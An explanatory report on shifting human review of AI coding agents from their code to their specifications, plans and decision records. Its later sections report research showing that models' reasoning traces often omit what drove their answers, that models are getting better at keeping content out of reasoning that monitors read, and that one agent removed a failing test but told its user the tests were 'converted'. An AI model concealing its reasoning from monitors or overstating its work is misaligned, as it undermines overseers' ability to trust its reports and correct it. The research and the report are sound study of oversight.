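# Reviewing design rationale instead of code when AI agents build whole systems

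## What is reviewed when an agent builds a whole system

In design review, someone other than the author examines a software system's specification, architecture or plan, usually before anyone writes the code. Software teams have long used it alongside code review, in which a colleague reads the code. A coding agent can now produce the design and code of a whole system together, and far more code than people can read. One response is to focus human review on the design and its rationale, meaning the recorded reasons for each decision, the assumptions behind it and the alternatives the author rejected.

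### Coding agents and pull requests

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model receives a request in ordinary language and replies with an action, such as opening a file. Conventional software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model produces the next action. The loop continues until the work is complete or the agent needs an answer from a person. With tools for searching and editing files and running programs, an agent can write a feature, run the tests, read the error messages and correct its mistakes with little human input.

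Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company uses its Claude models in its own work. A few years ago, staff copied short snippets of code from a chatbot into their text editors. Now agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. In March 2024, the company's best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later its best model could complete tasks that take twelve hours.

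Most teams keep a project's code in a shared repository and do not let anyone change it directly. Instead, a person or agent opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into the project. The pull request includes a "diff", which shows the lines added and deleted. Automated tests run, and a reviewer reads the diff, asks questions, then accepts, adjusts or rejects the change. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) describes the same procedure for agents' drafts, in which the agent does the first pass and a person takes over from there.

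This style of review is fairly recent. According to Coblenz's university slides, teams used to hold formal inspections, where people met to read all the code. Inspections found bugs effectively but were too slow for most settings, so teams moved to reviewing each change as it arrived. At least one reader has to be someone other than the author, since authors tend to miss flaws in their own code. Reading one another's changes also spreads knowledge of the system through the team and teaches newcomers a lot.

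Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep up with new code without anyone planning for it, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. But an agent can write a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph.

### Why reading every line stops being feasible

In September 2026, agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests on GitHub, the largest platform for hosting code. That was more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which drew on GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). The true share is at least that high, because GitHub counts only the agents it can detect. But it is a share of pull requests, not of lines of code, and it may include drafts that people later rewrote or rejected. According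 to Rojas, 87% of agents' pull requests change several files, compared with 79% of other pull requests. Among a million repositories of critical open-source software, agents' share of contributions is lower, but it rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026, according to AI World (2026).

The largest figures come from Anthropic, which stated in its October 2026 securities filing for a stock-market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September. An amended filing in November repeated the claim. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the average daily volume of code per engineer in the three months to 30 September 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Engineers there increasingly "direct and review" instead of writing line by line. But Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del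 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, notes that the company does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, and does not disclose how much of the code goes into use without human edits.

Such definitions can change the result considerably. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier 90% claim by Anthropic's chief executive and put the AI share of merged lines nearer 50%. The share is nearer 90% only if one also counts code such as scripts that were run only once. For the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic gave the multiple for output as eight for the "typical" engineer, and said this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. A rise from eight to 45 in one quarter is large enough that some of it may come from a change in what the company counts.

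For a reviewer, though, the amount of code matters regardless of its value. If a colleague needed ten minutes a day in 2024 to read what one engineer produced, reading 45 times as much would take seven and a half hours a day.

Individual engineers report output on a similar scale. Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that he had shipped 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude (Fortune, 2026). Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta who now builds alone, running 20 to 30 agents in parallel and shipping around 40 pull requests a day. Both engineers are at the far end of the range. Orosz (2026) gave a more ordinary estimate in *Ideas* in June, writing that developers were generating at least twice as much code as six months earlier.

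Human reviewers have not sped up to match the agents. The textbook chapter *Modern Code Review* (Duerschmid) collects studies in which reviewers' effectiveness falls sharply once a pull request exceeds 200 to 400 lines, and it advises against sessions of more than 60 to 90 minutes. *We Have a Code Review Problem* (Bejar, 2026) describes a developer under pressure to review a single pull request with more than 40,000 lines of changes. At 400 lines per session, 40,000 lines would take 100 sessions, or roughly three working weeks of full-time review.

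In practice, people stop reading the code. Osmani cites measurements by Faros AI, a company that tracks 22,000 developers, on teams that moved from low to high use of AI. The median duration of a review rose by 441.5%, and the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%. Osmani warns that Faros has an interest in how it frames these results, because it sells products to teams with this problem. Greiler, in *When Agentic Coding Breaks Code Review*, reports a similar pattern at Salesforce. Code volume there grew by about 30% and pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 changed lines, while the time reviewers spent on the largest ones levelled off or fell. Salesforce took this as a sign that reviewers could no longer engage meaningfully with every change.

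Agents' code is hard to review for reasons besides its volume. Looney, in *Code Review (As We Know It) Must Die*, objects that a diff contains only lines of code, without their intent or design, so the reviewer has to reconstruct both before judging anything. This was easier with a human author, because someone on the team already understood the change. Agents do produce reasoning as they work, but most tools discard it once the diff exists, and Osmani quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". The code can also be needlessly long. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that agents' fixes were consistently longer than the reference solutions on a standard set of real bug reports. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* (2026) cites research in which agents' changes introduced more redundancy than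 human ones, and warns that agents' changes are too easy to approve because they tend to look tidy.

### From intent to running system

In *Taking Agentic Engineering End to End*, Morris (2026) draws a sequence that runs from idea to specification, build, review and finally working software. Dividing the build into its parts gives a chain of six links, which helps show what people should review. Suppose a clinic manager asks an agent for a system that texts patients a reminder the day before each appointment.

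| Link | What it is | What could go wrong at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | What the person wants to achieve | The manager wants fewer missed appointments and has not thought about patients who refuse texts |
| Specification | A statement of what the system must do and the limits it must respect, without saying how | It lacks the rule that a message must not reveal the reason for a visit |
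| Architecture | The main parts, how they connect, and the decisions that would be costly to change later | Reminders go out from a copy of the calendar that the system makes each night, so a patient who cancels in the morning still gets one that afternoon |
| Implementation plan | The agent's written proposal of what it will build or change, in what order, and how to check the result | The agent proposes to test with ten appointments, though the clinic has thousands |
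| Code | The program itself | A faulty time-zone conversion sends the texts at three in the morning |
| Running system | The program at work, with real users, data and machines | The phone company blocks the messages because too many go out at once |

Faults at the early links seem to matter more as agents get better at producing code that runs. Wang and colleagues argue from a range of studies that failures now come more from misunderstanding what the user wanted. They describe a "clarification spiral" in which the agent starts building without working out the constraints the user left unstated, the user rejects the result and adds instructions, and new misunderstandings follow. Tests may not catch these misunderstandings. Developers rarely write tests before they prompt an agent, so the agent usually writes them along with the code, and they are not independent evidence. If an agent has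 misread the clinic's request, it can write a program that passes its own test but doesn't do what the manager wanted.

Other faults appear only in production. In Morris' experience, more problems emerge there than teams expect. For instance, a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging flag in about two hours, by working through the running jobs and trying one setting at a time. A reviewer of the upgrade's plan probably would not have found the problem, and a careful reader of the code might well have missed it too.

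Much of the argument about review depends on distinguishing two kinds of defect in the chain. A design defect is a fault in what someone decided, and correct code reproduces it. The clinic's nightly copy of the calendar is a design defect because, even with flawless code, patients would still get reminders for appointments they had cancelled. An implementation defect, such as the time-zone conversion error, enters with the code although the design was sound. A reviewer could spot the nightly copy in a one-page description of the architecture before any code existed, but finding it in the diff would mean inferring it from many files. The time-zone error appears in no design document, so someone has to find it by reading the code, testing it or hearing from a patient.

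The line between design and code is less clear than the definitions suggest. If neither the specification nor the plan mentions time zones, the agent decides how to handle them while coding, and the result could be called either an omission in the design or a mistake in the code. An agent that builds a whole system makes many such choices, and people who read only the documents will not see them.

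### The proposal to review the design

The proposal is for people to examine the early links closely, including the reasons for each decision, and to read the code selectively or not at all. Many tools already have a "plan mode" suited to this review, in which the agent may not edit files until a person accepts its plan. Tests and automated reviewers then do much of the code checking.

Supporters of reviewing design rationale instead of code differ mainly in how much code they think people should still read. Chen has largely stopped reading it. He writes detailed plans, lets the agents work on them for hours, and relies on an automated gate to check the code before it merges. Monperrus argues in *The End of Code Review* that human code review is no longer necessary for anyone.

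Large companies have so far been more selective. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, Uber's review tool estimates the risk of each change and directs developers' attention to the risky ones. Meta's RADAR system reviews changes of low to medium risk automatically and sends riskier ones to people. DX, which studies developers' productivity, reports that RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes, and that those it handled caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of the rest. Because Meta gave RADAR the safer changes, the comparison does not show how well it would review the riskier ones.

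Engineers who favour design review argue that most of the human thinking now goes into the plan, and that code has become easy to replace. Laughing Meme's *On AI and code review* describes how an engineer came to this view after submitting their first large AI-generated pull request to colleagues. The engineer argues that an objection to the design used to waste the effort that had gone into the code, but now the person who submitted it can correct the plan and run the agent again. On this view, colleagues should spend their time on the plan and on how to verify the result, while whoever directs the agent answers for the code.

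Engineers who still read every line, or think somebody should, doubt that the code can be trusted to match what people approved. When the Linux journalist Jonathan Corbet posted an article in favour of relying on specifications, the developer Lars Marowsky-Brée replied that this would be enough once AI translates specifications into code reliably and reproducibly. Kent Beck, who works with agents himself, still wants to check whether a change does what he asked for and whether he and the agent will both still be able to modify the code. Some maintainers would rather limit incoming code than read less of it. Armin Ronacher gives the example of Pi, a project that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers do not yet trust.

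## What the agent submits: specifications, plans and decision records

A reviewer who does not read the code depends on the documents the agent submits. Some tools produce a one-page plan and others a folder of linked files, and these documents vary a lot in how much of the reasoning they include.

### Plan mode, step by step

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the manual for its coding agent Claude Code, describes plan mode, which holds back edits until the developer accepts a plan. The developer turns it on with a key press or by typing a short command before a request. Claude then explores the project by reading files and running commands. Any command outside a built-in list of harmless ones needs permission, either from the developer or from a second model that checks commands before they run. Claude then writes a plan and asks how to proceed. The developer can send the plan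 back with requested changes as many times as they like, or edit it in a text editor. When the developer accepts the plan, plan mode ends and Claude starts editing. The developer also chooses then whether to approve each edit or let Claude continue in "auto mode".

In auto mode, a second model checks Claude's actions, and Claude is encouraged to keep working instead of stopping to ask questions. The accepted plan may therefore be the last thing the developer looks at until Claude has finished. New sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team subscriptions normally start in auto mode, so those developers get plan mode only if they or their team choose it. Plan mode's block on edits does not apply in sessions where the developer has enabled the option to skip permission checks.

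Other companies' versions differ mostly in what the agent may do while it explores. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes an agent for a data platform that can search the code and ask clarifying questions but cannot run destructive commands. Continue's *What is Plan mode?* describes a stricter design in which the agent keeps only the read-only built-in tools and cannot run terminal commands. The stricter design is safer for the project's files, but the agent has to guess at facts it could have checked by running commands, such as whether the existing tests pass.

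A plan's usefulness depends heavily on what the developer asks for. Anthropic's training lesson *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* tells engineers to ask what the change could break, which step is riskiest and which options Claude rejected. It also tells them to keep revising the plan until an engineer who never saw the conversation could build the change from it alone, and then to save the plan alongside the code.

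The lesson's sample plan is for a web page where customers check the status of a claim. It is about ten lines long and lists the files that will change, the order of work, the risks and the proof that the work is correct. One risk is that an existing service accepts only 50 requests per second, so the new page must cache responses. Engineers following the lesson are supposed to ask about the options Claude rejected, but the sample has no place to record them. If the answer stays in the conversation, a colleague who later opens the saved plan won't see it.

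### The staged documents of Spec Kit and Kiro

Tools for "specification-driven development" divide the plan into several documents, and the developer can correct the agent after each one. One such tool is Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit from GitHub that works with about 30 coding agents. According to GitHub, each stage produces a text file that the next stage uses.

A team starts with a "constitution", a list of rules that every plan must respect. Microsoft's *Diving Into Spec-Driven Development With GitHub Spec Kit* (2025) gives the example of a team that wants all its applications to work from the command line. The developer then describes what they want and why, and the agent expands this into a specification containing user stories, which are short accounts of what someone wants to do with the system. In the template that Mintlify reproduces, each story has a priority and a way to test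 it, and each requirement has a number. The specification leaves out technical choices, which go in the plan. The developer supplies the preferred technologies and constraints for the plan, and the agent works out the details. Finally, the agent splits the plan into tasks small enough to build and test separately.

Even a careful request leaves a lot unsaid. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* gives the example of asking an agent to add photo sharing to an app, which could leave it to guess thousands of requirements. Spec Kit's instructions tell the agent to make informed guesses about most gaps, list them as assumptions, and mark no more than three points for the developer to clarify. GitHub's *Spec Kit* also recommends running a "clarify" command before planning. According to Mintlify, the command asks the developer at most five questions per session, about things like the type of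 database or how to handle two people changing the same record. That is few for a whole system, so a reviewer should probably read the list of assumptions as closely as the requirements.

A reviewer could read a whole Spec Kit plan without learning why the agent picked one database over another. The plan template has a table for simpler alternatives that the agent rejected, but the agent fills it in only when the plan breaks a rule in the constitution. A separate research file lists the ordinary choices, with the reason for each and the alternatives considered.

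Reviewers also have a lot to read. Plannotator's *GitHub Spec Kit Framework Profile* links to everything Spec Kit's planning stages produced for one feature, a reliable way to notify other systems about events. The output includes a constitution, a specification, a plan, research notes, a description of the data and a list of 69 tasks. When GitHub launched the toolkit, it conceded that "reading walls of text can be tedious".

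Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon, uses three files, for requirements, design and tasks. Its requirements follow a fixed pattern, as in this example from Kiro's *Feature Specs*: when a user submits a web form with invalid data, the system shall display errors next to the relevant fields. Because the sentence names one event and one response, a tester can turn it into a test almost word for word. The design file covers the architecture, data, error handling and testing approach. Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow* gives the reviewer a job at each stage, such as adding missing cases to the requirements or questioning the choice of technology. Its list of the design file's contents doesn't include rejected alternatives, so a reviewer may have to ask for them.

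Before the design stage, Kiro can check the requirements for problems. According to Kiro's *Analyze Requirements*, these include conflicting requirements, vague phrases such as "large files", and missing cases in which several people use the system at once. Kiro turns each problem into a question with two possible answers. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* explains that the developer can choose an answer or let a language model choose. If the model chooses, it may fill a gap in the requirements that no person has considered.

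Developers can easily go through all the stages without reading much. A Kiro guide tells users that they can give detailed feedback on the design or just type "LGTM" ("looks good to me") and move on. For features the developer considers well understood, the Quick Spec option generates all three files without stopping for approval. A full set of documents is therefore weak evidence that anyone reviewed them.

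### What a reviewer can disagree with

A reviewer can object only to a statement that might be wrong, and "The system will handle bookings reliably" is too vague to dispute easily. Suppose the clinic from the earlier example asks an agent to build a system that lets patients book appointments online. The agent's plan would need at least six kinds of statement before someone at the clinic could argue with it.

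Scope is what the agent will build, which here is a way for patients to book, move and cancel appointments on the clinic's website. Exclusions are what it will leave alone, such as payments and the doctors' private calendars. Exclusions matter because agents sometimes do more than the task requires. Picón (2026), in *AI Can Write More of the Code*, imagines a phone app whose first search feature covers only items already on the phone, under a plan that excludes changes to how the app stores data. Picón would reject a rewrite of the storage even if it passed every test. A reviewer would find it harder to object if the plan had never mentioned storage.

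The plan should also list what the agent could not inspect. At the clinic, the agent can read the program's files but has no access to the hosting company's control panel, which shows how many servers are running. Neither the Spec Kit plan template nor Kiro's list of contents has a heading for this. Such a heading may be the most useful one to add, because agents write about their guesses as confidently as about what they have checked.

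The agent then has to give its evidence for each assumption. A reviewer can put more trust in "Only one server runs" if the agent found it in a configuration file than if the agent assumed it because most small clinics have only one server. Some developers make their agents tag every claim as verified, cited or assumed, and a person has to confirm the assumed ones before later work can depend on them.

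A decision record needs to list the alternatives the agent rejected and the reason for rejecting each. AM Digital's *Decision Record Template*, which the company uses for its own engineers, requires both. The list shows the reviewer which options the agent considered. If an option is missing, the agent may not have thought of it.

Finally, an acceptance criterion is a pass-or-fail condition that the finished system must meet. For the clinic, one criterion could be that if 100 patients request the same slot at once, exactly one gets it.

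### One decision, recorded badly and well

The clinic's most important rule, requirement R1, is that no two patients may hold the same slot. In decision D1, the agent chooses whether to enforce this rule in the application's code or with a database constraint.

With application code, the program checks whether a slot is free and then saves the booking. Suppose Ana and Ben both try to book 10:00 on Tuesday at almost the same moment. The program finds the slot free for Ana. Before saving her booking, it checks for Ben, finds the slot still free, and saves both. Programmers usually prevent this with a lock, which makes Ben's request wait until Ana's is finished. But a simple lock exists only in the memory of one server, so if Ana's request goes to one server and Ben's to another, neither waits.

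A database constraint is a rule that the database applies to every change. Here the rule would allow only one active booking per slot. All the servers save to the same database, so it accepts whichever booking arrives first and rejects the other, no matter how many servers there are.

The agent chooses application code, relying on assumption A1, that only one server runs. It then writes a decision record, a short document that states one design decision, its context, its reasons and its consequences. A weak record of D1 might read:

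> D1: The application prevents double bookings by checking that a slot is free before saving. This approach is simple, robust and easy to maintain.

All of this may be true on the day the agent writes it. But the reasons would suit almost any decision, and a reader would not learn that there was another option, let alone that the choice depends on the number of servers. Most reviewers would approve it, since they have nothing to object to. A good record of the same decision takes about a minute to read:

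| Part of the record | Entry for D1 |
|---|---|
| Requirement | R1: no two patients may hold the same slot |
| Decision | The application uses a lock while it checks a slot and saves the booking |
| Reason | This needs no change to the live bookings table, which reception uses all day |
| Rejected alternative | A database constraint allowing one active booking per slot. It works with any number of servers, but adding it means changing the live table |
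| Assumption | A1: only one server runs |
| Evidence for A1 | The configuration file in the project lists one server |
| Not inspected | The hosting company's control panel, which may add servers at busy times |
| Consequence if A1 is false | Two patients can get the same slot, and no error appears |
| Acceptance criterion | 100 simultaneous requests for one slot leave exactly one booking |
| Reconsider when | The clinic adds a server or changes hosting company |

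The clinic's IT manager can review this without reading any code. She opens the control panel and sees that the hosting company adds a second server on Monday mornings, when most patients book. That makes A1 false, so she rejects D1.

A more experienced reviewer might reject it even if the control panel showed one server. Many hosting companies start the new version of a program before they stop the old one, so two copies run together briefly during every update. One server can also run several copies of the same program, each with its own memory. The lock works only if a single copy of the program is running, which is a stricter condition than A1. The acceptance criterion might not expose the problem, because a test against a single copy would pass.

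The reviewer might also notice that the agent could have used both options. The database constraint can guarantee R1 while the application still checks the slot early, so that it can offer Ben the next free time. Changing the live table would still need care, but the clinic would only have to do it once. Without the constraint, the clinic would have to remember A1 every time it changed its servers.

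### Older ways of writing down reasons

Designers tried to record their reasoning long before coding agents existed. *Issues as Elements of Information Systems* (Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel, 1970) proposed the issue-based information system, or IBIS, to help groups work through disputed planning problems. An issue is a question, a position is a possible answer to it, and an argument is a reason for or against a position. In IBIS, D1 would start from the issue of where to enforce R1, with application code and the database constraint as positions. Someone might object to application code because the lock fails with two servers, which raises the new issue of whether the clinic will ever run two. IBIS suits a live disagreement because people can add issues, positions and arguments as they talk. But the record follows the discussion, so a later reader may have to work through many exchanges to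 compare the options.

*Questions, Options, and Criteria* (MacLean et al., 1991) addresses this with a notation that sets the possible answers to a design question against the criteria for a good answer, and marks whether each option does well or badly on each criterion. For D1, the criteria might be that R1 holds with several servers and that the live table stays as it is. Application code does badly on the first criterion and well on the second, and the database constraint does the opposite. MacLean and colleagues meant designers to build an organised picture of the choices as they work, not a transcript of their discussion. The notation probably suits an agent better than IBIS does, since an agent working alone has no debate to transcribe. With the criteria and marks laid out, the reviewer can add a criterion, dispute a mark or propose a third option.

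Michael Nygard's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011) describes the format closest to what software teams use today. An architecture decision record has a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences, and fits on a page or two. Teams number the records and store them with the code. If they reverse a decision, they keep the old record and mark it as superseded. Nygard was thinking of newcomers who don't know the reasons for a puzzling decision and so can only accept or change it blindly.

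Nygard's format has no section for rejected alternatives, though an author can mention them under context. Many later templates add such a section. In a sample record from Panaversity's course on agent-driven development, the author chooses between gathering all sources before writing and researching each part while writing it. The record gives advantages and drawbacks for both. This is a good sign, because when only the rejected options have drawbacks, the author may have written the comparison after deciding.

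### Who pays for the record

These formats have existed for decades, but most teams kept such records inconsistently, if at all. Jonathan Grudin (1988) explained why this happens in *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, a paper about software for groups. With shared electronic calendars, the managers who called meetings got most of the benefit, while everyone else had to do the extra work of keeping a calendar up to date. Many people didn't bother, so the calendars were of little use to anyone. Grudin later applied the same reasoning to design records. The designer has to stop in the middle of a problem to write, and the benefit goes to a maintainer who may arrive years later. The more elaborate notations make this worse, because the designer also has to sort half-formed thoughts into issues, positions and arguments.

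Coding agents change this calculation in two ways. Drafting the record of D1 takes the developer almost no effort, because the agent can write it in seconds, in whatever format the team prefers. The developer may also benefit from the record much sooner, perhaps the following morning. An agent can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long project the software summarises earlier work or starts a new session. Picón points out that a summary may preserve a decision but lose the condition that justified it. For example, it might keep "Use a local cache" but omit that the screen has to work when the phone is offline. The next session could then undo the decision for what looks like a good reason.

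But someone still has to read the records and keep them accurate. Anthropic advises engineers to update the saved plan in the same change whenever the code departs from it, and suggests an automatic check to enforce this. Picón is sceptical when a small change needs a long chain of generated documents. The effort of writing used to give people a reason to record only what mattered. An agent can produce an equally polished record for the colour of a button and for D1, the decision about the servers, so a reviewer with 40 records to read may skim D1.

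Teams that let agents write the records will probably need a rule for which decisions to record. A reasonable rule would cover decisions that are hard to reverse and those that depend on something the agent could not check. D1 qualifies on the second ground even though moving the check into the database later would be fairly easy, because until someone did so, more than one patient could turn up for the same appointment. Because drafting takes an agent little effort, it can also give a plausible reason for D1 whether or not that reason influenced its choice.

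## Whether an agent's stated reasons can be relied on

Suppose an agent is building an online catalogue for a public library. It proposes installing a separate search engine because, it says, the database's own search would be too slow with two million records. A reviewer can treat this reason as a justification or as an explanation.

Suppose an agent says it chose a separate search engine because the database's own search would be too slow for a catalogue of two million records. If this is read as a justification for the decision, the reviewer can test it by loading two million records and timing the database's search. The result doesn't depend on how the agent made its choice. The stated reason can also be read as an explanation of how the agent decided, which implies that it would have used the database if the search had been fast enough. But perhaps the agent picked a separate search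 engine because most catalogues in its training data had one, and produced the reason afterwards. An explanation is informative only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the decision.

For any one decision, whether the stated reason is a good one usually matters more than whether it was the agent's actual reason. A library that commissions a catalogue, for example, needs one that works. The agent's actual reasons matter once the reviewer generalises from them. An agent makes many more choices than it records, and a reviewer who sees it weigh speed against cost in one record may assume it did the same everywhere else.

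An agent can also accurately report reasoning that led it to a wrong decision. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that consider an option that meets a documented requirement, then settle for one that does not. In its example, an agent first considers applying new data only to the fields that failed, which would comply. But the agent has also adopted a preference for keeping a particular error, which the task doesn't call for, and this preference makes a non-compliant option look good enough.

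### Why a tidied-up account can still be useful

Human designers don't record their thinking faithfully either. In *A Rational Design Process* (1986), Parnas and Clements argued that nobody designs software by reasoning in order from requirements to code. Customers don't know exactly what they want, important facts emerge only during the work, and designers bring favourite ideas from earlier projects. Parnas and Clements still advised designers to "fake" a rational process by writing the documents they would have produced by working in that order. They also advised designers who find a mistake to correct every affected document as if the new decision had been the original one.

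The argument depends on what readers want. Mathematicians seldom publish the first proof they find. They polish it because readers care whether the theorem is true, not how someone discovered it. Similarly, a programmer maintaining a system wants to understand it and has little use for the designers' false starts. Parnas and Clements departed from the ideal in one respect by recording every alternative they had considered and rejected, with the reasons, because they expected to wonder about them later.

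Most of this also applies to agents. A tidy comparison of two kinds of search is more useful to the library than a transcript of everything the agent tried, and the comparison can be correct even if the agent wrote it after choosing. But unlike a proof, which contains everything a reader needs to check it, a design document relies on facts about the world, such as how fast a search runs. Human designers who write up their work at the end have usually learned those facts along the way, while an agent may not have checked any of them.

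The list of rejected alternatives is the part of a design rationale that transfers least well to agents, because it is partly a claim about which options were considered. An agent may have added some options only because the template had a space for them, so a long list is not good evidence of a long search. The reviewer can still judge the comparison between the options on its merits.

### What reasoning traces leave out

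Many models write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether the trace contains the model's real reasons, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should include the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of whether models disclose the hints that change their answers, using six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so reviewers should not take length as a sign of openness. In Chen and colleagues' study, models that had learned in training to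 exploit hints for reward mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. One hint was a statement that a Stanford professor believed a certain wrong answer. The hints changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to size. The rate also depended on the hint. It was 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, and 79.4% for an answer presented as coming from a stolen answer key.

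These percentages depend on how researchers measure them. Young's main figure came from a single language model used as a judge, and a different procedure gave 82.6% on the same cases. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in the Anthropic one. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Both experiments found that traces often omit a cause, but neither gives a rate that a reviewer could apply to a software plan.

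*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) questions whether the test is fair, arguing that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to reconsider an option and find good grounds for it. A trace that gives those grounds but omits the hint may still report the reasoning that produced the answer. That might satisfy a reviewer of the library's plan.

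Reasoning traces seem to be most reliable when the model needs them to perform the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier research in which such reasoning tended to be faithful. A model that has to work through a long calculation in writing leaves most of it on the page. The paper also cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

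### Why traces are becoming less informative

As models improve, they need written reasoning for fewer tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release and tracks how "monitorable" they are. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines this as the extent to which monitors can catch a system misbehaving, for instance by reading its actions and reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2 December 2026), that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

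One test measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with an estimated limit of about six minutes for models that AISI had tested earlier. Choosing between two kinds of search is probably easier than a 40-minute problem, so a model like this could make that choice before its trace mentions it.

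AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the test does not show how often they leave things out in ordinary use.

OpenAI's view of its own models changed over the same year. In March, its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated the models' poor control over their reasoning traces as reassuring. In September, the company's documentation for GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor the model through its reasoning, according to the news site The Stack. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) expected monitoring to become harder as models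 become more intelligent. It based this on two indirect measures: how much a model can do without a trace and how well it can control the trace's contents.

All of this research concerns safety monitoring, which aims to catch harmful behaviour. A trace can be good enough for that and still be a poor guide to why an agent chose one database over another. Many reviewers also have to rely on what the agent writes for them, because the companies behind the leading closed models do not publish full traces.

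### What models tell the reader

Text written for a reader appears to omit more than the trace does. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint and searched the trace and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. Only the trace contained them in 55.4% of cases, both did in 32.4%, neither did in 11.8%, and only the answer did in 0.5%.

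This probably overstates the problem for design documents. The prompt asked the models to select one answer, not to defend it, so many had no particular reason to discuss the hint. Word searches are crude, since "consistent" counted as acknowledging a hint but could easily appear in a long trace for another reason.

An experiment that asked models directly for their reasons had worse results. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Einstein almost always appeared. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's trace, as if the model had written it, giving a reason to avoid Einstein. Some reasons were absurd, such as a hatred of humans, and others plausible, such as the misuse of Einstein's name by pseudoscientists. Across 50 such questions,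 the share of lists that included the expected item fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and type of reason.

The researchers then asked the models why they had left the item out. When the inserted reason was absurd, the models disclosed it in 1% to 18% of cases. When it was plausible, they disclosed it in 14%, 35% and 71% of cases, depending on the model. Otherwise they tended to give a more respectable reason, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. This may not be concealment, because some chat software removes a model's earlier reasoning before the next question, which leaves the model to guess. But a reviewer who asks an agent why it made a decision last week may well be questioning an agent that has also lost its earlier reasoning, and the answer will be just as fluent.

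Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a language model to search real coding sessions for "overselling", where an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. In one session, an agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but told the user in its summary that the tests in that file had been "converted", with a tick beside the heading. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions at Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. At the higher rate, a team that runs 40 sessions a day would see a severe case about every day and a half.

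The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For instance, a model would judge whether a patient had heart disease and explain its answer. A second language model, acting as the observer, would then predict the first model's answer for a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without it.

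The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, it gains 9 of the 30 points available, a score of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decision-making that outsiders lack. The results were similar when the researchers used reasoning traces instead of explanations written for a reader.

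But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every observer made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

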